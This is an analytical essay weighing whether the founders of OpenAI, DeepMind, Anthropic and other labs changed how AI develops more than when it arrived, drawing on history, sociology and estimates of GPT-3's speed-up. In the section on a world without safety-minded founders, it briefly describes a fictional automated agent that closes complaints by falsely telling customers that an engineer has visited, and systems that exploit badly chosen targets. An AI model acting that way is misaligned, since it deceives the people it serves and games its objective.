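# Did AI's founders shape how it develops more than when it arrives?

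## The question and its terms

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had proposed the idea to the entrepreneur Elon Musk in an email that May. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through OpenAI's blog and a lawsuit between the two men. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab that aimed to build general AI, in 2014.

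Altman's decision could have changed when powerful AI arrives. A second well-funded lab might have brought that date forward by adding money and urgency, or pushed it back a little by splitting up researchers who would otherwise have worked together at Google. The decision could also have changed how people built AI, since Altman wanted a non-profit to own the technology on behalf of the world. It may well have done both. The question is whether the founders of the main AI labs have had more effect on when capabilities arrived or on the safety practices, openness and control under which they arrived.

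There are three broad answers. The first is that founders mainly changed the character of AI development, because the technology was coming anyway. The second is that they also changed the date, by betting on methods and raising sums that others would not have risked so soon. The third, sceptical answer is that competition and governments decide both how AI develops and when it arrives, and that founders who resist these pressures fall behind those who do not.

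### Timing and character

A timing effect is how much earlier or later a capability arrives because of one person or lab. A character effect is how one person or lab changes safety culture, openness, release norms or governance, regardless of when the capability arrives. In this report, "character" refers only to how people develop AI, and "model values" refers to the stable dispositions of an AI system.

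OpenAI's early emails contain an example of each part of a character effect. Safety culture is the weight people in a lab give to preventing harm when that means giving up something else, and Altman's June 2015 plan made safety "a first-class requirement". Governance is who decides and who can overrule them. The same plan gave five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, the final say on how to use the technology for the good of the world.

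Release norms are the rules and habits that determine when and on what conditions a lab lets outsiders use a system. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Several labs have since published scaling policies, which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities.

Openness is how much of its research and models a lab shares. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, told his fellow co-founders in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". A lab is most open when it publishes a trained model's parameters, known as open weights, so that others can run and modify the model.

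These emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted than of what the lab later did. Altman wrote the 2015 plans while seeking a backer's support, and the plans changed quickly. By November, a board of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders to be chosen later had replaced the five names, and Musk objected to the structure within two hours of receiving it.

Timing and character also overlap. Altman still leads OpenAI, and in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) he says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. If OpenAI follows that rule, the rule is a character effect, and any delay it causes in a capability's arrival is a timing effect. It seems better to record both than to classify the decision as only one.

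### The labs and their founders

In this report, a founder is someone who started a lab or holds controlling authority over its AI work. This includes Mark Zuckerberg, who started Meta as a social network and still controls it. It excludes early researchers such as Yann LeCun, the first head of Meta's AI research lab, whose influence needs separate treatment. Each organisation below has at some point been a frontier lab, a company that trains models close to the most capable of the day.

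| Lab | Founders | Start |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (owned by Google since 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | 2010 |
| Meta's AI effort | Mark Zuckerberg | 2013 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | 2015 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | 2021 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 2023 |
| xAI | Elon Musk and others | 2023 |

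### Counterfactuals, replaceability and persistence

A founder's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that person or lab had been absent and the most likely substitute had acted instead. Nobody can observe this second history, which is called the counterfactual. It includes a substitute because someone else usually fills an attractive opening. Replaceability is how closely the substitute's choice would have matched the founder's.

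It is hard to judge how replaceable Musk was, even with figures for his donations. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI later said, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), that Musk donated under $45 million to the non-profit and other backers gave over $90 million in total. Those figures make him look fairly replaceable as a source of funds. But they come from OpenAI, which he was suing, and some of the other donors might have stayed away without his name on the announcement. He also offered to call wavering recruits himself, and an equally rich substitute might have persuaded fewer of them.

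The philosopher William MacAskill defines two more general terms in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Persistence is how long a state of affairs lasts once somebody has brought it about. Contingency is the extent to which that state depends on a small number of specific actions. Without those actions, a very contingent change would not have happened for a very long time, or ever. His example is *Jane Eyre*, which nobody else would have written if Charlotte Brontë had not. He contrasts it with the loss of the glyptodonts, large armoured mammals that human hunters helped to wipe out about 12,000 years ago. Their absence may last until the end of the universe, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because other hunters would probably have killed the last of them a little later.

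MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) set this out more formally in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They factor the value of any feature of the world into its significance (its average value per unit of time) and its persistence. They then ask how much of that value one agent's decision accounts for, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

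When the subject is a founder, it is convenient to fold the two ideas together and let persistence mean how long the difference made by a choice lasts. The glyptodonts show why the wording matters. Their extinction is permanent, but the difference made by the particular hunters who finished them off lasted only until the next hunters would have arrived. A pure timing effect has the same shape. If a lab brings a capability forward by six months and changes nothing else, then the world has the capability for six months when it otherwise would not, and after that the two histories agree on the point. (They may still disagree about what people did with those six months, and how much either sort of effect is worth in the long run is a further matter.)

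A character effect has no fixed end, but it can wash out, meaning that an early difference fades as later pressures make outcomes more alike. A delay can also wash out if there is an overhang, meaning unused computing power and know-how that let a late starter catch up quickly. The hope is that character effects will instead spread through a race to the top, in which one lab's safety practice leads rivals to adopt it.

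Whether a difference fades over time depends partly on how many stable arrangements are possible. MacAskill makes this point about biological evolution, where contingency can be high if there are several equilibria, or if there is only one and the population is slow to reach it. The same reasoning applies to AI labs. If a company can sustain itself either by publishing its model weights or by guarding them, its early choice may last. If only guarding them is viable, a company that starts out publishing its weights will do so for some years and then stop.

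Historians disagree about such counterfactuals even when they have two centuries of archives. MacAskill contrasts two views on the abolition of slavery. David Eltis thinks a general trend towards liberal thought made abolition very likely, while Christopher Leslie Brown calls antislavery organising "odd rather than inevitable". Claims about what AI would have looked like without Altman or Hassabis should carry at least as much uncertainty.

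### Plekhanov on individuals and the general trend

The dispute is much older than computing. Leonid Grinin's survey *The Role of an Individual in History* (2010) describes a group of French historians of the 1820s who believed that great figures could only intensify or slow the realisation of something inevitable. This is close to the view that individuals affect only timing. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov adopted part of it in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898) but gave individuals somewhat more influence. He held that influential people can change the individual features of events and some of their consequences, while other forces determine the general trend.

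Plekhanov argues that individuals do have influence, sometimes a great deal, but that the organisation of society determines who has it and how far it extends. His example is Louis XV of France, who let his favourite, Madame de Pompadour, protect an incompetent general during the Seven Years' War, in which France lost its best colonies. Plekhanov says the king's weakness for women mattered only because French society let no one challenge a king's whims. The same weakness in his cook or groom would have had no historical significance.

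Plekhanov argues that the trend itself comes from the productive forces (roughly, a society's technology and skill) and the social relations that grow up around them. An individual's personal qualities cannot remove the needs that these forces and relations create. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, somebody else would have taken his place, and his party would still have lost power, perhaps some months earlier or later than it did. If a different general had taken Napoleon's place, Louis-Philippe might have come to the throne in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830.

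Plekhanov then explains why people resist this conclusion. When Napoleon took the role of the soldier who restores order, he kept every other general out of it, including Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte, who had all been candidates. Because nobody saw them try, observers credit Napoleon personally with the social power that raised him, a mistake Plekhanov compares to an optical illusion. Elsewhere he expresses replaceability as arithmetic. Suppose that an event needs a sum of circumstances S by a date T, and that S includes one person's effort a. If that person goes to sleep, S − a remains. If somebody else contributes an equal effort b, the event still happens on time. If nobody replaces a capable worker, it happens later, less fully, or perhaps not at all.

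Plekhanov counts shifts of date as individual features of events, alongside differences of policy, so he cannot be cited for the view that AI founders change the character of AI's development *more* than its timing. He thinks individuals can change both, within wide limits. For example, he supposes that Napoleon's substitute might have been more peaceful and never roused the whole of Europe against himself, which would have been a very large difference. He also allows an exception to his account of the trend, conceding that individuals may affect the productive forces directly if they have a talent for technical improvements, discoveries and inventions. AI labs hire for this talent. He later narrows the exception by saying that if A had died before solving a problem, B, C or D might have tackled it, but this leaves open how long they would have taken.

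Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, objects that Plekhanov's treatment of free will and determinism is unsatisfactory and that the whole issue is largely irrelevant to Marxism. Shaw finds more insight, but also weak points, in Plekhanov's discussion of how much individual action explains. Shaw's objection is useful beyond Marxism. Plekhanov spends many pages showing that people who believe an outcome is inevitable can still work hard for it. Altman's email fits this description well, moving in a few lines from "AI will happen anyway" to a plan for a new lab. Plekhanov's argument explains a motive for starting the lab, but not how much difference the lab made.

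It is also hard to tell where the trend ends and the features begin. Plekhanov agreed with the historian Karl Lamprecht that even Bismarck at the height of his power could not have returned Germany to a natural economy, one without money. Grinin replies that Germany was distributing goods by ration card during the First World War, and that within a few more decades there were planned economies in which money had lost its former role. No single person brought about rationing, so the example does not support the great man theory, but it does suggest that people are bad at judging in advance what their era rules out.

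### Comparing months with policies

Months and policies have no common unit, so "more" in the question needs a substitute for one. A workable choice is to replace the founder with the likeliest alternative and ask how far each outcome moves across its plausible range:

share of range = (actual outcome − outcome under the substitute) ÷ (highest plausible outcome − lowest plausible outcome)

In an invented example, a founder brings a capability forward by six months, and it could plausibly have arrived at any time within a ten-year span. The timing effect is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percent of the range. Three of the five frontier labs also adopt a certain safety policy, where only two would have done so under the substitute. Adoption could have been anywhere from none of the labs to all of them, so the rise from 40 to 60 percent is a character effect of 20 percent of the range. By this measure, the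 founder changed character four times as much as timing.

Usually nobody can be sure who the substitute would have been, so the shift should be an average over the candidates. If there is a 60 percent chance that the substitute would also have secured the extra adoption, the founder's contribution falls from 20 points to 8.

The result also depends heavily on the range, even when nothing about the founder changes. If the range is two and a half years instead of ten, the same six months make up 20 percent of it, and the two effects are equal. If the range is one year, they make up 50 percent, and the effect on timing is much larger than the other.

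Much of a ten-year span may reflect forecasters' ignorance of how hard the technical problem is, and no founder controls that difficulty, so dividing by the whole span makes every founder's effect on timing look small. There is a good case for holding the difficulty fixed and counting only the spread of dates that different people's choices could have produced. If that spread is two years, the six-month shift is 25 percent of it, a larger share than the policy's.

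The adoption range can be adjusted in the same way. Perhaps, under any founder, customers and regulators would have made two of the five labs adopt the policy, and one lab would have refused it. The plausible range then runs from two labs to four, and one extra adopter covers half of it. Counting labs also gives a small company the same weight as the one training the most capable model, and a policy that staff ignore the same weight as one they follow. Anyone making the comparison for a real founder needs to settle these choices before looking at the result, because a modest change in either range can reverse it.

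## The case that founders changed AI's character more than its date

The argument that founders mainly changed AI's character starts from the premise that many groups have the ingredients for a new capability, but only a few people decide how a given lab behaves.

1. The date at which a capability arrives depends mainly on chips, data and published methods, which many groups can obtain.
2. If one founder had been absent, another group with the same inputs would have reached the capability soon afterwards.
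3. A lab's safety practices, openness and governance depend on a few people with authority, and the market leaves those people room to choose.
4. The likeliest substitute would have chosen differently.
5. New staff inherit the early practices and other labs copy them, so the difference lasts.
6. Founders therefore changed character more than timing.

Shared inputs determine when AI arrives only if more than one group has them. One lab might have a method that nobody else knows, or one founder might be the only person able to raise the money. Another group must also have wanted to try, and a company can own the chips and read the papers for years without concluding that a much larger model is worth building.

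How much one founder affects the date of AI's arrival depends on how many other groups are willing to build it. Suppose several equally able teams work independently, each has the same chance of success every year, and any one of them alone would take 12 years on average. With n teams, the expected wait for the first success is 12 ÷ n years. With six teams it is 2 years, and removing one raises it to 2.4, a delay of about five months. With two teams it is 6 years, and removing one raises it to 12, so the first success is expected six years later.

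Founders are free to choose their lab's practices only if the lab can spend money on safety or hold back a product without losing customers, staff and investors to a rival that does neither. Patient backers or a large technical lead can give founders that freedom, and a close race can remove it.

The two claims about substitutes are also in tension, because a substitute must resemble the founder closely to leave the date unchanged but differ from the founder to change the practices. Both claims can be true if the substitute would have matched the founder's pace without sharing the founder's concerns. That is a reasonable guess about a large company that already had the chips and the researchers. It is less reasonable if the people who took general AI seriously early on were largely the same people who worried about it, because a substitute who didn't share their worry might also have moved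 more slowly.

Finally, inheritance and copying need their own evidence, since an early practice can wash out and rivals might have adopted it anyway. (The copying of scaling policies is the obvious case among AI labs, and it needs separate treatment.)

### Simultaneous discovery

The best-known evidence that individuals hardly affect dates is that different people so often discover the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, AcaWiki's summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, that nobody can know it in advance, and that it does not depend on a single inventor. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, Kevin Kelly (2010) writes in *Convergence*, a chapter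 of his book *What Technology Wants*. They found six people who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and asked whether the existence of railways and electric motors had made the electric railway inevitable.

The sociologist Robert Merton stated the preconditions more carefully. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition matters here because somebody who founds a well-funded lab to build general AI may be the reason that many investigators turn to the problem. In that case, the founder helped make the discovery inevitable.

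A list of discoveries made more than once cannot show how many were made only once. Merton's answer, in 1961, was that apparent singletons are "imminent multiples". Researchers who hear that somebody else has succeeded usually drop the work, so nobody records how close they were. Kelly supports this with surveys. Of the 1,718 American academic scientists Warren Hagstrom surveyed, 46 percent said others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 percent said three times or more. Jerry Gaston surveyed 203 British high-energy physicists, of whom 38 percent said they had been anticipated once and 26 percent more than once. But these figures cover whole careers. If others anticipated two of a physicist's fifty papers, that doesn't show that somebody else was about to write the other forty-eight.

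The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce in a large population. Kelly takes this to mean that who found what was essentially random. But a Poisson distribution also includes possible discoveries that nobody makes. Their share is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. If λ is 1, then 26 percent of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37 percent have exactly one, and 37 percent have none in the period. The share with none doesn't fall to 5 percent until λ is about 3. So people can miss many possible discoveries even when the list of multiple discoveries is long.

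Some of the evidence concerns dates directly. Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45 percent of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent, within a year. Such disputes arise only when the inventors were close in time, so the gaps for inventions in general are presumably longer. For an extreme case, Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks somebody else would have found relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes that the greatest genius can get ahead of the inevitable by perhaps ten years, which treats Isaacson's minimum as roughly a maximum. Ten years would be a very large timing effect for an AI founder.

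Rival AI labs read many of the same papers and buy similar chips, which is the situation Ogburn and Thomas had in mind. But many of the inventors on their list could build a prototype in a workshop, so many people could try. Training a frontier model requires somebody to commit a great deal of money before anyone knows whether it will work. That reduces n in the calculation above, perhaps to a handful, and with so few teams, the absence of one can delay a development by years.

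### Inevitable forms and chosen details

Kelly thinks the general form of a technology is inevitable in roughly the era when it appears, but its specifics depend on the inventor's personality, the available resources, the surrounding culture, who pays, and luck. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In Kelly's view, some kind of electric incandescent bulb was inevitable, but it didn't have to be a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb.

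Kelly borrows an explanation from Danny Hillis, an experienced inventor. Perhaps ten thousand people see that electricity could be used for lighting. A thousand of them think of a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the details, ten build something reliable, and one persuades the world to adopt it. As an idea becomes more concrete, fewer people share it and the outcome depends more on who they are. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them.

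His most useful example for AI comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams (in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and three places in the United States) independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. The teams used different notation and assumptions, and they disagreed about the formula's importance. Four largely ignored it as mere theory, while the other two used it in their experiments, and one of them went on to make a bomb.

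These teams resemble AI labs more than lone inventors do, since they were secretive, expensive and in a race. All six teams had the idea, and the formula was clearly going to be found, but how seriously each team took the idea helped determine when, or whether, that team had a working device. In AI, a published method may likewise be available to everyone for years before anybody builds a large system with it. Whoever decides to take it seriously then affects the date, even though the method itself was inevitable.

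Kelly's evidence from prehistory has a similar limit. He and a statistician compared the order in which 53 inventions appeared in three separate regions and found a correlation of 0.93. That is strong evidence that inventions follow a common order, but not that they arrive at the same time. Kelly also reports that West Africans made steel centuries before the Chinese did. If history were replayed many times, powerful language models might always come after cheap graphics chips and still come 20 years earlier in some replays than in others. Kelly accepts that a real proof would require running history again.

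Treating safety rules and boards as "specifics" in Kelly's sense extends his argument. A bulb works with several shapes of glass, so the choice costs the inventor little. A rule that delays a product may cost its lab a lot of money, and market pressure then affects the choice. Kelly's distinction suggests that character is open to influence, but his examples don't settle whether most of that influence comes from the founder, the investors or the surrounding culture.

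### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Deaths are a better test, because they remove a person for reasons mostly unrelated to the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper a scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life, they used a topic-matching algorithm to find related articles, and treated the paper and those articles as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist and 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

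They then compared the change in each affected subfield after the death with the change in its matched controls over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any growth or decline shared by the two groups. Total output, excluding the dead scientist's own papers, rose by about 5 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Former co-authors published 20.7 percent less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. After five years, these outsiders' gain had fully offset the co-authors' loss.

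The direction of research changed more clearly than its volume. Most of the new authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on other, more recent literature, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The fields changed direction gradually, and Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not overturn earlier results.

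This seems to fit the argument, since an important scientist's death left the quantity of work about the same but changed its content. However, the number of papers is only loosely related to when any particular discovery is made. A field can publish as much as before and still reach an important result five years late. The change in direction after the scientist's death also implies that the scientist had influenced the field while alive, but that some of this influence faded within a few years.

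How much of the scientist's influence faded seems to have depended on who remained. Outsiders entered the field less where the scientist's former collaborators sat on grant panels or received a larger share of the field's funding. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as correlations, and not all of the differences are statistically significant. Still, the results fit the idea that a person's choices last longer when like-minded colleagues control funding.

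The paper advises against applying its results to fields with a different structure, such as "big science", where the need for capital concentrates work in a few large teams. Frontier AI is rather like that. A biologist can enter a new subfield with an existing laboratory and an ordinary grant, which helps to explain why output recovered so well. Few outsiders can replace a missing AI lab, so its absence might delay progress more than a scientist's death does. On the other hand, AI founders have more direct control over practice than these scientists had, because a founder who runs a company can decide what its staff do. Only three of the 452 scientists sat on a panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in their last five years, and only three edited a journal. The scientists seem to have kept outsiders away mainly by being formidable. The study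 is therefore weak evidence that AI founders do not affect timing, and somewhat better evidence that people at the top can affect direction.

### Founders' models in Silicon Valley start-ups

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies directly studied whether companies keep their founders' practices. From 1994 its researchers visited young technology firms in and around Silicon Valley. They asked founders what organisational model they had in mind at the start, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind now. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm, how the firm chose them, and how it controlled their work. In the "engineering" model, for example, a firm hires people with the skills for particular tasks, attracts them with interesting work and relies on their peers to control how they work. In the "star" model, it hires elite people for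 their long-term potential and trusts them to govern themselves as professionals.

In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) analysed 100 of these firms and found that the founder's model shaped which personnel policies a firm later adopted and when. It also helped predict how soon the firm appointed its first full-time personnel manager. They concluded that the early choice strongly constrained later ones.

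The models themselves were less durable. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared founders' models with those of the current chief executives at 156 firms. The two matched at 94 firms (60 percent). But at 48 of those 94, neither model fitted any of the five recognised types, so they counted as a match even though they could be quite different. Of the 86 firms that began with a recognised type, 46 (53 percent) still had it. On a stricter measure that counts a change in any of the three features, 49 percent of all the firms had changed. Most of the firms were no more than ten years old.

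Whether a founder stayed in charge made a large difference to whether a firm's model changed. In *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), the model had not changed in any respect at 64.3 percent of the firms where a founder was still chief executive, compared with 23.6 percent of those where somebody else had taken over. Some of the founder's influence may survive the handover, because the founder's original model predicted how heavily a firm was staffed with managers and administrators when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's model did not. The researchers had to rely on founders' memories, which may have been selective, although some founders admitted that their first ideas had been naive.

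Hannan and colleagues also found that changing the model roughly tripled the risk that a firm would later fail, while appointing an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect. They measured the models before the failures occurred, so failure cannot have caused the change. But firms already in trouble may have been more likely both to change their model and to fail. If the effect is real, the share of older firms that still follow their founders' model is high partly because many firms that changed theirs have failed.

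Of the evidence from outside AI, this comes from the organisations most like AI labs. They were young technology companies, mostly competing for scarce specialists who could easily leave. But the models concerned employment, and an employment model can help a firm recruit and keep the people it needs. A safety rule may do that too, for staff who care about it, but it may also reduce revenue, which gives later managers a reason to drop it that they wouldn't have for dropping a popular way of hiring.

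AI labs have also grown far beyond the size of a typical start-up. Hannan says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the project (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company expands, and that moving to them from a star model is dangerous. Founders and chief executives told the researchers that investors sometimes pressed for tighter control when money was short. The star model draws on academic science, where many AI researchers trained, and only 6 of the 13 firms that began with it still had it. When firms changed their model, the extra departures were concentrated among their longest-serving employees. If that happens in AI labs, the people most likely to defend an early safety practice will leave soon after the lab begins to abandon it. The Stanford results support the moderate view that founders' practices often last for several years, and last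 much better while the founder remains in charge.

### A world without safety-minded founders

The argument depends on what AI would have been like without these people, which one writer has imagined in a short piece of speculative fiction. In the story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, never talks to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

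In this scenario, progress starts slowly. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, still appears, but companies start buying chips on a large scale years later than they really did. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. Cloud companies sell language models as dull infrastructure and leave safety to the customer. They see little point in paying people to compare a model's answers to teach it which ones humans prefer. At one telecoms firm, an automated agent closes complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The firm apologises, and suppliers respond to such incidents by adding monitoring dashboards.

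Then the large companies notice that bigger models work much better. By the beginning of 2027 they are spending billions on these models, training them on better hardware than the real labs had in 2024, and using them internally right away. Capabilities start more slowly than in the real world but rise more steeply, and by the end of the story they are roughly where a fast real-world forecast would put them. Safety has become urgent by then, but automated systems already run much of the economy's logistics and finance.

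The author says this is a story, not evidence. It is a reply to people who blame Yudkowsky and his allies for speeding up AI by inspiring the labs, and who assume that without them there would have been more time to make AI safe. The story has some force against that assumption. A single coherent case in which AI starts later and is still less safe is enough to show that, even if they sped AI up, we would not necessarily have been safer without them. It doesn't show how likely such a case is, and another writer could just as easily invent a cautious research group at Google.

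The story also gives less support than one might expect to the claim that founders hardly affected timing, because the effect varies by capability. Without the founders, language models comparable to the first version of ChatGPT arrive years late. Only more advanced capabilities arrive at about the same time as they do with the founders, because an overhang lets the late starters catch up.

The catching up also depends on an event that the absence of AI founders would not cause. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others under pressure from European regulators, and chips become much easier to produce. Without the licensing, the late surge would probably be slower, and the founders' effect on the date would be larger.

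It is also hard to tell which of the missing people matter. The researchers Hinton and Russell and the writers Yudkowsky and Bostrom might have persuaded engineers at Google to take the dangers seriously even if nobody had founded DeepMind or OpenAI. To isolate the founders' effect, the story would have to keep the researchers and writers and remove only the labs.

Some safety work appears even in this world. Suppliers train models on human preferences to reduce complaints, though they call it "variance control". Regulators demand human review of some automated decisions. A few labs study why their systems exploit badly chosen targets, because the resulting breakdowns cost money. An estimate of what the real founders added should leave this work out, since customers and regulators would have asked for it anyway.

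## The case that founders also brought the date forward

The view that founders hardly affected timing assumes that several groups were ready to fund large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, that no company other than OpenAI would have funded them on such a scale so early. If she is right, the technology could have come years later without OpenAI.

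### OpenAI's bet on scale

Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network these models use. Alec Radford of OpenAI used it to build GPT-1, which attracted little attention. He then worked on a larger version, GPT-2, with Dario Amodei, who ran safety research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and Amodei concluded from it that enlarging language models was perhaps the fastest route to general AI.

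Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train one model. At the time, a training run on a few dozen chips counted as large. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed it. OpenAI published the resulting model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in May 2020.

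Hao's evidence that nobody else would have made this bet is largely what other companies did after they had seen it succeed. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its chips and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT, released in November 2022, threatened their business. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, and when the leadership showed no interest, they put together what chips they could find. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei added large models to their research without stopping anything else. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have got $1 billion to develop the technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it was for.

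These executives hesitated even after seeing GPT-3, so they would presumably have hesitated longer without it. Hao concludes that OpenAI went first because it combined billionaire backers and an unusual ideology with Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money.

The Microsoft deal shows how the money and the models depended on each other. Bill Gates was the last holdout against a first investment in OpenAI. Its video-game player and robotic hand did not impress him, because he wanted a model that could digest books and help with research. In April 2019 some OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Without an early language model to show him, OpenAI might not have got the money to build the next one.

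According to Big Think, Hao interviewed more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it. Their accounts are good evidence of what the lab and its rivals decided, but weaker evidence of what the rivals would have decided without OpenAI. Participants in a famous project also have some reason to remember it as one nobody else would have attempted.

Other companies did train models of this size before ChatGPT. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta matched GPT-3 in May 2022, after 23 months, and released the weights. Hao claims only that nobody else put "unqualified sums" into scaling until ChatGPT. These examples don't disprove that, since a company can train one very large model while spending most of its research budget on other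 things.

The seven months are also not an estimate of how long DeepMind would have taken without OpenAI, because OpenAI helped prompt DeepMind's work on scaling up language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for this work. Irving has said that DeepMind began it soon after he arrived and that OpenAI's GPT-3 then gave it an organisational push.

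### The "moderate accelerationists"

A 2025 essay uses much of this history against Anthropic. Its author calls the lab's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped AI up a great deal and gave poor safety reasons for doing so. The essay focuses on eight people who worked together at OpenAI, most of them on GPT-2 or GPT-3, and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. The author argues that they sped AI up twice, first by scaling GPT so fast and then by starting a safety-minded company that competed on capabilities. The author admits the essay is one-sided and says Anthropic's staff already make the opposite case well.

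Amodei had argued inside OpenAI that it should scale its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before a careless rival caught up. The essay's author replies that OpenAI lost this head start because its papers and demonstrations alerted rivals, and that it soon sold access to GPT-3 anyway. This seems a fair criticism of the plan, which depended on release decisions that Amodei did not control.

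The researchers also believed that if they didn't scale language models, another company soon would. The author disputes this, citing Hao and adding that even Google was then avoiding training on copyrighted text. The author argues that if Amodei's circle had refused to scale GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested and OpenAI might have run out of computing power.

This argument involves two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. In one, OpenAI never exists, so neither Altman's fundraising nor Radford's first model happens. In the other, OpenAI exists but Amodei's circle refuses to scale. Sutskever was already keen to test his belief in larger transformers, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available, so the refusal seems more likely to have led to a smaller, somewhat later GPT-3 than to none at all. Amodei was also an employee at the time, so part of any speed-up is due to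 an early researcher rather than to OpenAI's founders, although they gave him the chips.

Some readers who defended the labs conceded that the labs had sped up AI. One agreed that GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI and brought no direct safety benefit, but still thought it better for people who worry about AI to be in the lead. This reader feared an alternative much like the late, steep rise in the story of a world without safety-minded founders. The two sides disagreed more about whether the acceleration was worth it than about whether it happened. Their agreement is only modest evidence that it happened, because both sides belong to a community that knew these researchers well, and people tend to overrate the influence of their own circle.

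### Guesses in years, months and weeks

The essay's author guesses that OpenAI brought forward the arrival of a ChatGPT-like product by at least a few years, but gives no calculation. Three years would be 30 percent of a ten-year range of plausible dates.

For GPT-3 alone, one analyst did try to calculate how early it was, by estimating when specialists would have expected a model that used so much computing power. The average trend in training runs pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 really appeared. But the largest models often used about ten times as much computing power as the trend, and allowing for that moved the expected date to July 2020, a gap of only 2 months. A researcher who had trained large models at another lab thought GPT-3 had pushed the field ahead by about a year. The analyst gave these three answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

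0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The published estimate was 11 months, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17. It depends on how the methods are weighted, which is a matter of judgement, and the second method alone gives 2 months. The calculation also measures how surprising GPT-3 was rather than how long the world would have waited for a substitute. The analyst separately guessed that knowing of GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18.

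Anthropic's early effect was probably smaller. In a 2023 online debate, one participant guessed that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by 3 to 5 months. Anthropic put competitive pressure on OpenAI, which had few other close rivals and could otherwise have waited longer before releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

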